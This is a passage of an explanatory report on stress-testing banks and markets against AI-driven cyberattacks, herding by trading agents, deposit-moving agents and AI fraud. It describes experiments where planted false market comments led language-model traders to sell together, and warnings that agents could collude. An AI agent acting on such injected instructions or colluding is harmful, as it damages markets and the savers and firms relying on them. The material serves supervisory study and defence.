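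The ECB used both methods in its 2024 cyber resilience stress test. In the scenario, all preventive measures had failed and an attack had damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All 109 participating banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. A sample of 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test and received a visit from supervisors. Limiting the recovery test to a sample was a sensible compromise, since a live recovery takes up scarce staff and can itself cause an outage. The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans in place but had room to improve.

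AFME, which lobbies for banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale markets, has asked the ECB to delay threat-led penetration tests and on-site inspections, because this work needs the same specialists who are fixing software flaws. That is a fair reason to delay some penetration tests, which would mostly add to a list of flaws that is already too long. It is a weaker reason to delay recovery tests, because a bank that expects to fall behind with its fixes has more need to know how it would recover.

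### When the backups are not clean

Many recovery plans start from last night's backup, which is little help if an intruder has been altering records for weeks or has hidden a backdoor in the programs stored with it. To prepare for this case, Bailey asked that firms be able to restore critical systems from bare metal. British regulators took up his request in guidance they proposed on 19 November 2026. According to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026), they expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without relying on backups that may be compromised.

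The difference in time can be large. Suppose a bank can restore last night's backup in 10 hours. If it cannot trust that copy, it has more to do, and the times below are again invented:

| Step | With 20 days of suspect data | With 1 day of suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Build clean machines from the makers' original software | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Find and fix the flaw the intruder used | 6 hours | 6 hours |
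| Load the last trusted copy of the data | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Re-enter and check payments, at 500,000 an hour | 40 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 76 hours | 38 hours |

The table assumes a million payments a day, as in the earlier example of altered records. If the bank had compared its records with other banks' every evening, it would have caught the alteration on the first day and saved 38 hours. The bank would still miss a 24-hour tolerance, because building the machines alone takes a full day. A desk exercise that assumed a clean backup would have produced a time of 10 hours, well within the tolerance.

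When a bank recovers from an attack, it is easy to forget to fix the flaw that let the attacker in. A bank that reinstalls the same software also reinstalls the flaw, and an attacker with a frontier model could be back within hours. If the software's maker has no fix yet, the bank has to choose between staying closed and reopening with the flaw still there but protected in some other way. The scenario should therefore specify whether a fix exists, since this may affect the recovery time more than anything the bank does.

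### Tracing effects between firms

Once the firms have answered, the authority has to combine their answers, because plans that work separately may depend on the same help. In the illustrative scenario, six banks lose online banking at hour 24. Suppose each has a contract with the same recovery specialists and tells the authority that it will restore service in 24 hours. If the specialists can help only two banks at a time, the first two will restore service after 24 hours, the next two after 48 and the last two after 72. A supervisor who tested each bank separately would miss the delay at the last four.

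Other firms' precautions also lengthen the outage. When a bank is under attack, its partners may disconnect from it to stop the attack spreading. The 2024 test led the Bank of England to stress that firms need to understand how disconnection works, so that they can stay connected to market infrastructure where the risk allows. Reconnecting is also slow because partners want proof that the bank is safe. If the bank's systems are ready after 24 hours and its partners take another 12 to check them, customers wait 36 hours, but the bank's own recovery figure would be only 24.

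Payments can remain late after a payment system reopens because it has a backlog to clear. Suppose the large-payment system stops on Monday morning and reopens on Thursday morning, with three days of payments waiting. If it can handle one and a half times a normal day's payments, each day it clears that day's payments and half a day of the backlog, so the last late payment goes through on Thursday of the following week. An authority that measured the disruption only until the system reopened would report three days, even though some customers had late payments for nine working days.

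Manual routes that can handle a tenth of normal payments would hardly shorten this, but they could carry the payments whose delay would do the most harm. Choosing those payments means putting some customers ahead of others. For the 2024 test, the FCA confirmed how its rule on treating customers fairly applies when firms prioritise transactions that matter for financial stability. Without that confirmation, a bank could easily have lost time early in a real crisis while its lawyers debated this small legal point.

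Suppliers are often missing from this part of the exercise. The Bank invites all systemic firms to take part voluntarily, in rotation, while institutions it does not regulate take part as observers and advisers. A cloud company in that role can correct a bank's mistakes about its service, but it may not have to show how fast it could recover. If the scenario allows 12 hours for the cloud company to recover and the bank needs another six, the total is 18 hours and the bank passes a 24-hour test. If the cloud company actually needs 48 hours, the total is 54 and the bank would fail. The result depends on the cloud company's recovery time, which the bank cannot control and the authority may not be able to check.

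Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a warning against relying on a single supplier of critical software.

### Judging the result and following up

It is more useful for a test to show what would have to change than to report a pass or a fail. The illustrative scenario breaches the end-of-day tolerance on its first afternoon, whatever the banks do. To clear the three-day backlog within two days of reopening, the payment system would have to process five days of payments in two, so it would need capacity for two and a half times a normal day's payments. The operator can find out what that capacity costs, and the authority can decide whether it is worth paying for.

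The authority also needs to interpret self-reported figures with care. A bank that measured 76 hours in a live rebuild may be better prepared than one that took a figure of 20 hours from a document. If the authority ranked the two on those numbers, it would reward the bank that had done less work.

One argument against penalties is that if a bad result led to a higher capital requirement, banks would have a reason to choose optimistic assumptions, and the authority would learn less. The Bank of England describes its tests as exploratory and publishes themes from them. The ECB said in advance that its 2024 test would not feed directly into the extra capital it asks banks to hold, although supervisors used the findings in their broader annual assessment.

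But a test without consequences can leave problems unfixed. In July 2026, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the largest euro area banks. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), told them to deal without delay with weaknesses that supervisors had already identified, including through the 2024 test. Some findings were evidently still open about two years later. A fair compromise would be to penalise a bank for missing an agreed repair date, but not for a poor recovery time. The authority could then require a live test of the part that failed, which is cheaper than repeating the whole exercise.

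### The programme for 2026 and 2027

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote in an April 2026 letter that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in several kinds of cyber and operational testing, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. CORST26, the stress test the Bank launched that month, is about the failure of a cloud company and other suppliers. In October, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group ran an industry-wide simulation of a disruption at a global cloud provider.

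Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that, according to the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report*, the 2027 test will include a frontier AI scenario. The Bank will examine how the disruption could affect financial stability, and how individual firms and the whole sector respond and restore their services. It is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. In the survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

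Before that, in December 2026, the Bank plans an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once. Firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years, according to The Paypers. At that rate, if each incident takes five days to resolve, about six are open on an average day. Most are presumably minor, but officials would have to work out quickly which were connected, and the same few people might be handling all of them.

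The regulators' November proposal on cyber resilience, which is open for comment until 26 February 2027, fits the same approach. Katharine Braddick heads the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. She said regulators need confidence that firms can "detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents", according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* (2026). The guidance would not create new rules, but A&O Shearman expects it to influence how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps, which gives executives a personal reason to rehearse a rebuild. It would not cover the British branches of overseas firms, so one of those branches could be the weak point in a London-wide test without falling short of the guidance.

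The ECB has started by asking banks for action plans instead of running a new test. Buch's letter gave the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly until 31 October 2026 to submit plans with resources, responsibilities and deadlines, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). In the short term, Buch wanted banks to protect internet-facing systems, install fixes faster, watch their networks more closely and check that suppliers could keep up. The longer-term work includes replacing old systems and improving recovery. To free up staff, she moved the deadline for a yearly IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, and left changes to inspections to be decided case by case.

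An action plan records what a bank intends to do, so it cannot show how long a recovery would take. Buch suggested exercises that could, covering very fast attacks, previously unknown software flaws, destructive attacks, and failures of suppliers or cloud services. The ECB also promised to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. This comparison could be more useful than any single plan because it would show the ECB if, for example, 60 of the 110 banks intended to call the same recovery company, which none of them could see from its own plan.

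Publication is the slowest part of the British programme. The Bank launched CORST26 in April 2026 and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. On the same timetable, the findings of the frontier AI test would come out in summer 2028. The Bank could share early lessons through the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which it set up in July 2026, but the only financial firms in the forum are those that already have access to advanced models. Smaller firms, the victims in the mildest of the ESRB's three stories, would need another way to get those lessons.

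## Testing whether AI agents trade and move money alike

Cyber stress tests simulate a failure, but AI agents could also cause a shortage of cash when each one works as its owner intended. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents responding to similar information could speed up the movement of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react.

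Suppose twenty funds each run an agent with the same sensible instruction to sell $10 million of a company's shares if the price falls by 2%. Each sale pushes the price down by another 0.5% of its starting level, which hardly anyone would notice on its own. But if all twenty agents sell in the same minute, the price falls by another 10%, and there may be few buyers left at any reasonable price.

Agents might sell at the same time because they run on the same model, read the same data, pursue similar goals, or copy one another. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, using models from different developers would not stop agents from selling together if they are all reacting to the same news feed.

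### How a weak link becomes a large order

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two agents' orders move together. It is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall in step. Suppose N agents each place one order a day, counting purchases as positive and sales as negative. The orders average zero over time and have a standard deviation of σ. The variance of their total has one term for each agent and one for each ordered pair of agents:

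variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order:

σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

As N grows, 1/N shrinks towards zero and the expression settles at ρσ². Adding more agents cannot push it any lower.

The table applies this to 1,000 agents whose orders have a standard deviation of $1 million. It assumes that the total is normally distributed and that the market can absorb $200 million of net selling a day before prices fall sharply.

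| Correlation | Standard deviation of the average order | Standard deviation of the total | Days with net selling above $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03σ | $32 million | Almost none |
| 0.01 | 0.10σ | $105 million | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.55σ | $548 million | 36% |

If the correlation between two agents' daily orders is 0.01, a supervisor comparing them would need more than 150 years of data to distinguish it from zero. The correlation would show up much sooner in the total orders of all the agents, which swing about three times as widely as they would if the agents were independent. Supervisors should therefore look at what agents do as a group.

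The agents' share of trading also matters. If only 200 of the 1,000 traders are agents with a correlation of 0.3, and the rest trade independently, the market exceeds its $200 million limit on about 4% of days. With 20 such agents, the total varies by $33 million, almost the same as with none.

### What happened when language models traded

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation for language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, five times each, and averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. The scenarios varied recent price moves, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its true value. The researchers then removed the part of each model's orders that the price gap explained and compared the remainder across all 21 pairs of models.

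Pairs of more capable models were more similar in their remaining behaviour. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The shared part was about half of a single model's variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.5.

That figure is probably too high for real orders. Averaging five answers removes much of the random variation that would make real agents differ. The remaining behaviour includes reactions to analysts' views, and those reactions might be sensible. The link with capability is suggestive, but each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Most of the models were small and cheap, and a large fund might use better ones.

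The researchers next put language models into a simulated market for one stock. Its true value jumped from $100 to $120 in round 33 of 100 and dropped to $90 in round 66. The models saw a noisy estimate of this value, while "noise traders" bought and sold at random. Each setting used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and the researchers ran each one five times.

Prices became more accurate as language models replaced noise traders. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but placed the smallest orders for a given gap, so it corrected mispricing more slowly. Similar behaviour helped here because the models were all correcting the same error.

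In the last experiment, every agent also read eight market comments each round. When the comments were a mix of ordinary market talk, prices were still more accurate than with noise traders alone. Sharing a source of information therefore did no harm by itself, but it did harm when all eight comments claimed that the value estimate was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. Suppose the price is $100 and the value estimate is correct at $120. An agent that trusts the estimate buys, but one that cuts it by 25% gets $90 and sells.

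When only language models traded, the false comments raised the average pricing error to five to seven times that of a market of noise traders. Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With the ordinary comments, the figure was 100% for all three.

This is good evidence that language models can all fall for the same false story, but weaker evidence that they would do so in a real market, where some traders would read something else and a careful firm would not let a news feed give its agent instructions. The experiment also cannot show liquidity disappearing, because its market maker (the firm that stands ready to buy and sell) always kept its buying and selling prices 0.5% apart. Real market makers quote worse prices when they are losing money, and may stop quoting.

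Language models look less prone to herding when each has its own information. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave them a classic laboratory test in which each trader has a private clue about an asset's value and can see what others did. The models relied mostly on their own clues, more than people do. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, they could be led to follow the crowd where this was the best strategy.

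Following the crowd can be rational. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, its price stays at $50, and each trader has a clue that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders' clues point to $100, so they buy. The third trader's clue points to $0, but the three clues together still imply a 70% chance that the asset is worth $100, so she buys too. Everyone after her buys for the same reason, whatever their own clue. If the asset is worthless, there is a 9% chance that the first two clues are both wrong and start a run of mistaken purchases. In a real market, the price would rise as people bought, making such runs less likely.

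How alike agents behave also depends on the type of AI. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes simulations that compared language models with reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error. The language models coordinated less but were harder to predict. Less coordination is welcome, but unpredictability makes stress testing harder because a supervisor needs more runs to learn what an agent might do.

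### When agents follow one another

Agents can also act alike without responding to the same news. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) sets out a mathematical theory in which each agent's decision depends partly on what the others do, so small reactions amplify one another. If agents defer to others more under stress, their behaviour develops a shared component even though no outside shock has hit them all.

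A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose 1,000 agents would each sell $100,000 for reasons of their own, and each also sells an extra amount equal to a fraction d of the average agent's sales. Average sales are then

$100,000 ÷ (1 − d)

When d is 0.2, the agents sell $125 million in total. If a nervous market makes them raise d to 0.8, they sell $500 million, even though none of them has received bad news. A rule such as "reduce risk when other traders are reducing theirs" would have this effect, and many risk managers would consider that rule prudent.

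Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameters and describe fitting the theory to real data as the central open problem. The theory shows that this route is possible, but not how much real agents defer to one another. A laboratory could estimate this deference, d, by showing an agent the same news with and without a report that others are selling, and comparing its orders.

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they gave the agents different things to react to. Hansen and Lee's traders had private clues, which gave them a reason to trade differently. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same estimate, and later the same false comments. Nagaraj and Lee's theory assumes that agents react to one another. Whether agents in a real market would herd probably depends more on their data and instructions than on a general tendency of language models.

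The remedy is disputed. Nagaraj and Lee want to limit shared dependence on any single foundation model, a large general model on which firms build their own products. In the experiments by Ross and colleagues, however, capable models from different companies still behaved alike. Using several models should protect the market from a fault in one of them, but it may do much less when the models all interpret the same news in the same way.

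### Building a market test

A test should begin with agents that resemble the ones firms use, including their instructions, data and limits on what they may buy. Two funds using the same model with different instructions may behave quite differently, and a test of a bare language model told to "trade this share" would miss this, though it is easier to set up. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, suggests also varying features such as how much freedom an agent has, how directly its decisions lead to trades, and how much of its behaviour supervisors can see.

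The market needs rules for matching buyers with sellers, and market makers that can lose money and leave. The organisers then apply a shock and measure market liquidity:

- the spread, which is the gap between the best price for buyers and the best price for sellers;
- depth, or how much anyone can trade close to the current price;
- the size of the fall in price;
- the time until the price, spread and depth recover.

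Measuring only pricing accuracy would be misleading, because a market can price a share accurately on most days and still be unable to absorb a large sale on its worst day.

The organisers should try at least three shocks: true bad news, false bad news, and a large sale with no news. Agents that respond well to true news may still spread a false story, and the sale without news shows whether they follow one another. They should then repeat each shock with different shares of agents in the market, as Ross and colleagues did in steps of 20 percentage points.

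A test can separate the effect of shared models from that of shared data by varying them independently. The correlations below are invented, and the dollar figures come from applying them to the 1,000 agents in the earlier table.

| | Different data | Same data |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | ρ = 0.05; total varies by $226 million | ρ = 0.30; total varies by $548 million |
| Same model | ρ = 0.10; total varies by $318 million | ρ = 0.40; total varies by $633 million |

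If all the agents start with the same model and the same data, giving them different models reduces the variation by only 13%, while giving them different data halves it. With results like these, a supervisor should worry more about a dominant news or data supplier than about a dominant AI company. Different correlations could reverse that advice, so all four combinations of same or different models and same or different data are worth running.

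It is easy to do too few runs to detect rare crashes. Ross and colleagues ran each setting of the false-comment experiment three times, which is enough to reveal a large effect on the average. But if a certain mix of agents causes a crash in 5% of runs, three runs would miss it 86% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. With 100 agents and 100 rounds, a single setting would then require 590,000 decisions. An authority with a limited budget would do better to test a few settings thoroughly than to test many settings three times each.

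The test also needs to compare the agents with the traders they would replace. People and simple trading programs herd too. Ross and colleagues mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules helped to briefly wipe out nearly $1 trillion of market value. The Bank of England wrote in November that many government bond markets have hedge funds that borrow heavily and use similar strategies, and that their selling appears to have contributed to a rise in French bond yields. If the correlation is 0.2 among existing traders and 0.1 among agents, replacing the traders with agents makes the market safer. A simulation that compares agents only with random traders cannot show this, because random traders never herd.

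### Agents that move deposits

AI agents could affect banks even if few people trust them with a share portfolio, because an agent that looks for the best savings rate is a much simpler product. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that even legitimate agents acting for retail customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards. Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's central bank, said the same month that agents could move money faster and in response to smaller incentives, according to Sada El-Balad's *سنغافورة تحذر من مخاطر مالية جديدة مع توسع استخدام وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

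Agents' response to small gains may matter as much as their speed. Suppose a bank has a million customers with £10,000 each, and 30% of them let an agent move their savings whenever another bank pays at least 0.25 percentage points more. Few people would bother to switch for the extra £25 a year, but an agent would. If a rival starts paying 0.25 points more one evening, £3 billion leaves by morning. A bank with £2 billion in cash is then £1 billion short, even though nobody has doubted its solvency.

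Deposit insurance would not stop these withdrawals, because it works by removing the fear of loss and these customers aren't afraid. But the money has not left the system, so the rival or the central bank could lend the first bank what it needs.

Variety in the agents' thresholds would help more. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, the same rate rise would move only 15% of the agents' money, or £450 million. Testers should therefore find out which default threshold the popular agents use, since most customers will probably never change it. They should also include a false rumour and an outage at another bank, and record how much money leaves each hour and where it goes.

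A bank would currently struggle to run this test on its own customers. Barr noted that banks may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an agent, and Business Quarter reports that some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to accounts. Singapore plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would let banks check an agent's identity and permissions. The protocol is mainly meant to control who can move money, but a bank could also use it to measure what share of its deposits agents control, which is the figure most needed for the example.

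### Agents that manage a bank's payments

A bank's own agent could hold up payments by being too careful. Suppose two banks each hold £6 billion at the central bank and owe each other £10 billion. If the first sends £5 billion, the second can send £5 billion back, and after two rounds they have paid everything without borrowing. But if each bank tells its agent to avoid borrowing and to wait for incoming money before paying, neither agent sends anything, and £20 billion is still unpaid at the end of the day even though both followed their instructions.

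Human treasurers can get stuck in the same way, as the earlier account of liquidity hoarding showed, but they can telephone each other. A test for payment agents could give them an ordinary day's payments and then delay the money from one large bank. It should measure how much each bank borrows and the value still unpaid at noon and at the close. Low borrowing alone doesn't show that payments were made, because the two agents that never paid also borrowed nothing.

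Singapore's central bank plans to test agents that monitor liquidity and make payments using tokenised deposits (bank deposits in the form of digital tokens) or stablecoins (digital coins designed to keep a steady value). Such payments may settle within seconds at any hour, so a mistaken payment made overnight could settle before anyone at the bank notices it. The trial would be more useful for financial stability if it included several agents paying one another, since a single agent cannot get into a deadlock.

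### What the Bank of England knows about agents

The Bank was concerned about herding before it became interested in agents recently. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* describes a paper in which the Bank warned of herding but also said that better risk management and more personalised investment strategies could make firms less alike.

According to Business Quarter, the FPC judged in November 2026 that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, and it wanted safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give to agents. Two weeks earlier, FPC member Jonathan Hall had warned that trading agents could amplify volatility, threaten liquidity and even collude, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

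In the October survey by the Bank and the FCA, only 2% of full-survey respondents had given agents broad autonomy, which supports the judgement that use is limited. But Business Quarter reports that 46% had deployed agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. These shares and the 80% that use agents to support human decisions add up to more than 100%, so a firm could have several kinds. The survey counts firms rather than money, so a firm whose agent drafts emails may count the same as one whose agent moves £1 billion. An authority therefore cannot use the survey to find the agents' share of trading, which it needs for the formula.

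Human traders also doubt that agents will take over soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the survey results are consistent with their view. Gong likewise expects agents to work mainly under supervision in the near term.

Firms' use of AI could still change faster than a test programme can adapt. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Breeden told a central banking forum in June that trading firms used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She said this could change quickly, and she thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action. In the same speech, Breeden (2026) said it was up to the authorities to ensure the next technology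 surprise does not become a test of financial stability.

The Bank's main experiment is Project Logos, which it runs with the BIS and Germany's central bank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project puts language models in charge of simulated portfolios and compares their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints. The project's aims also include studying amplification under stress and trying out interventions.

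Comparing the models with rule-based managers is useful because it shows what the language model adds, but the project may still leave open whether agents herd more than the human managers they would replace. Portfolio decisions are also usually slower than minute-by-minute trading or an overnight movement of deposits. If the models choose varied portfolios, that would be reassuring about asset managers but would be little evidence about savings agents.

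In April the Bank told Parliament that it would test for herding, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Bank does not seem to have published any results yet, and the BIS still listed Logos as ongoing in June. The November warning therefore rests on reasoning and outside research. It is plausible, but it includes no figure for how much extra cash a bank should hold.

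Reports from firms could fill part of the gap. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. Near misses would be especially useful for studying herding. If five funds each report that an agent tried to sell at 10:02 on the same morning and that a limit stopped it, the regulator can detect the correlation before it causes a crash. But a regulator that looks for failures only within each firm could easily treat the reports as five minor events. The FSB's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, which cover management oversight, testing and incidents, have the same limitation, because a fund could follow all of them and still own one of the twenty agents that sell together.

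### Whether halts and limits would help

Stock exchanges already stop trading when prices fall too fast. Breeden said the Bank and its partners were considering whether markets need a similar safeguard against faulty AI models, either a market-wide halt or a "kill switch" that would stop or limit the models' trading. No published study seems to have tested either one with AI agents.

Ordinary trading halts have a mixed record. In the Flash Crash, prices began to recover just after a five-second pause in trading of a major share-index future, although they might have recovered anyway. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, because investors had rushed to sell as prices neared the trigger. A fast AI agent that knows the trigger could sell ahead of a halt more efficiently than a person.

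A halt gives traders time to find out what is going on, so it helps most when someone uses that time to correct bad information. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, false comments reached the agents in every round. If trading had stopped for ten minutes and the agents had then seen the same comments, they would probably have gone back to selling. A halt also prevents a fund that needs cash from selling, which can turn a market liquidity problem into a funding liquidity problem.

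A kill switch for agents carries a different risk, because using it while prices are falling could remove the buyers along with the sellers. In that experiment, the language models were the traders who pushed prices back towards true value when they had accurate information. Stopping only the agents that are breaking their limits or acting on information known to be false would be safer, but someone would have to identify them within minutes.

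Nagaraj and Lee are more pessimistic about controls that act once agents are running. In their theory, if an action is irreversible and no review can intercept it, monitoring and intervention cannot change the probability that it eventually happens. This follows almost directly from their assumptions, which don't always hold in finance. A price can recover after a bad trade, and a bank can hold a large transfer for an hour before making it final. The result is more worrying for instant payments, where a bank may have given up the chance to stop a transfer in exchange for speed.

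Chia suggested that financial institutions may need to limit agents' transactions to manage liquidity. In the deposit example, a limit of £2,000 a day for each of the 300,000 agents would reduce the first day's outflow from £3 billion to £600 million. The bank's £2 billion in cash would last three full days and run out on the fourth, giving the bank time to raise its savings rate or borrow. Customers could still log in and move larger sums themselves, for example to buy a house.

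But agents may adapt to the limit. If moving £10,000 takes five days, a well-designed agent has a reason to start earlier, perhaps when the rate gap is only 0.1 points, so withdrawals could become smaller and more frequent. Researchers should therefore tell the agents about the limit before the shock and give them time to adapt. Introducing the limit as a surprise would overstate how effective it would be after a month of use.

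## Testing for fraud, manipulation and collusion by AI

In the exploitation channel, people using AI, or AI agents pursuing profit, gain at the expense of customers, firms or markets through fraud, false information or collusion. The savings agents in the last example don't belong to this channel because they take nothing from anyone.

Most losses from fraud, manipulation and collusion fall only on the victims. A theft threatens the financial system only if it causes an important bank to fail or makes banks afraid to act on payment instructions. False information threatens the system if it makes many people withdraw money or sell assets at once, and collusion does so if it leaves a market too thin to absorb a forced sale.

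### How large a fraud would have to be

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-made imitations of his colleagues. The same loss, about £20 million, would be 0.4% of a year's earnings for a large bank that earns £5 billion a year. It would take 250 such thefts in a year to equal the bank's earnings, and if it had £40 billion of shareholders' equity, that would still be intact.

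Many small frauds are also unlikely to use up the bank's earnings. If the bank has 10 million customers and refunds each victim £2,000, criminals would have to defraud a quarter of its customers in one year to do so. The bank would almost certainly notice and start blocking payments long before that.

How much fraud involves AI is uncertain, partly because a victim may not know whether the voice on the phone was real. Total fraud gives an upper limit, and UK Finance put losses from payment fraud in Britain at about £1.17 billion in 2024. If the invented bank had borne all of these losses, they would have cost it 23% of its earnings. Even if fraud has doubled since then, the cost would be less than half of its earnings.

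Small banks are less able to absorb losses from fraud. For a bank that earns £10 million a year and has £100 million of equity, a single £20 million theft would equal two years' earnings, or a fifth of its equity. If several small banks use the same identity check and criminals learn to fool it, the banks could all have large losses in the same month.

Fraud could also disrupt payments even if it caused only small losses. Suppose a bank responds to convincing fake instructions by phoning the sender of every large payment before releasing it. With 10,000 such payments a day and ten minutes a call, the bank would need about 1,670 staff hours a day, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. With only 50 people, about three-quarters of the payments would be late, and the banks expecting that money could run short of cash.

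An authority can ask each bank for its fraud losses, including refunds to customers, as a share of earnings, and then work backwards to the number and size of frauds that would wipe out a year's earnings or breach the bank's capital requirement. It should also ask for the largest payment that one deceived employee could release, because an average loss rate would not show it. It could separately measure how many payments the bank can check by hand in a day.

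### False news in the markets

On 22 May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on social media. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes once officials denied the story. A 0.3% fall would force the invented fund that can hold shares worth five times its investors' money to sell about 1.2% of its shares, but the recovery would soon make that sale unnecessary.

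A single company's share price is easier to move than the whole market. In 2000, long before generative AI, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. This hurt Emulex's shareholders but did not disrupt the wider market. False news could threaten the financial system only if it hit an asset that many borrowers rely on, such as government bonds, or kept prices down long enough for lenders to demand their money.

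Both hoaxes mostly had to persuade people, but agents that read the news and trade on it could make the next one more damaging. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) rated 15 trading systems that academics had built around language models. Four of the nine criteria covered market stress, including whether a system could react quickly and limit its losses. The other five covered security, including false information, tampering, and the harm that a hijacked system could do to others.

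None of the 15 systems earned full marks on any stress rating, and 12 scored zero on at least one. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than four minutes to reach a decision. No paper described a system that both recorded where news came from and checked it against a second source.

A paper may leave out a control that its system has, so Wang and Saxena also examined the code, which was public for seven systems. An AI model rated each system's controls three times, citing the relevant lines, and a separate automated search checked for key features such as the ability to place orders. The code earned the same rating as the paper in 39 of 63 cases, a better one in 21 and a worse one in three. Nearly half of the better ratings came from code that could not place orders. All three worse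 ratings were for QuantAgent, whose code lacked the risk monitor and loss limit that its paper described. None of the seven systems had code outside the language model that enforced a limit on losses or positions.

These are research prototypes, and a large fund would normally have limits in the software that sends its orders, so the review is better evidence about what a small firm or hobbyist might copy than about large funds. The detailed ratings are debatable, since an AI assessment of the same papers disagreed with the human raters on 53% of judgements. The finding that the code lacks hard limits is firmer.

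To see what harm the missing controls might cause, Wang and Saxena gave three language models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. One model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case, almost always the whole position. The researchers then put hundreds of agents that followed these patterns into a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. With 300 or more agents, the false report made the price fall by at least 5% in every run.

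Those 300 agents held only about $9 million of shares in total. In the same market, a seller could spread $12 million of sales over ten minutes and lower the price by 2.6%. The agents did more damage because their orders all arrived within about four minutes, faster than other traders could buy.

The simulated share is thinly traded. If the number of agents needed grows in proportion to the depth of the market, the same effect on a share that is 100 times easier to sell would require 30,000 agents, all holding the share and seeing the story. Wang and Saxena cite a report by the broker Robinhood that agents traded more than 150,000 of its accounts in September 2026. The owners of those accounts presumably hold many different shares, so an attack on a large company would be much harder than the simulation suggests, but the idea is no longer absurd.

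Wang and Saxena also tested trading halts with AI agents, although the earlier discussion of halts said that no published study seemed to have done so. The table shows the average deepest fall after the false report, with 400 agents based on the measured behaviour of the DeepSeek model.

| Control | Deepest fall in price |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Agents stop trading after a set loss | 3.6% |
| A rule outside the model freezes agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% |
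| Agents act only if a second source confirms the news | 0.1% |

A simulated version of the pause that American exchanges apply to shares in large companies never started in 300 runs with the false report, because the exchange compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and that average was falling too. The simulation probably makes the freeze look more effective than it would be, because its "value traders" know what the share is worth and never run out of money. In a real panic, they might be unsure of its value or run out of money.

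The way an agent limits its losses also matters. When the researchers made agents sell after a 3% loss instead of just stopping trading, 400 of 450 simulated shocks turned into price falls of more than half, because each agent's sale pushed others past their limits. A supervisor who asks only whether a firm has a loss limit could therefore approve the more dangerous version.

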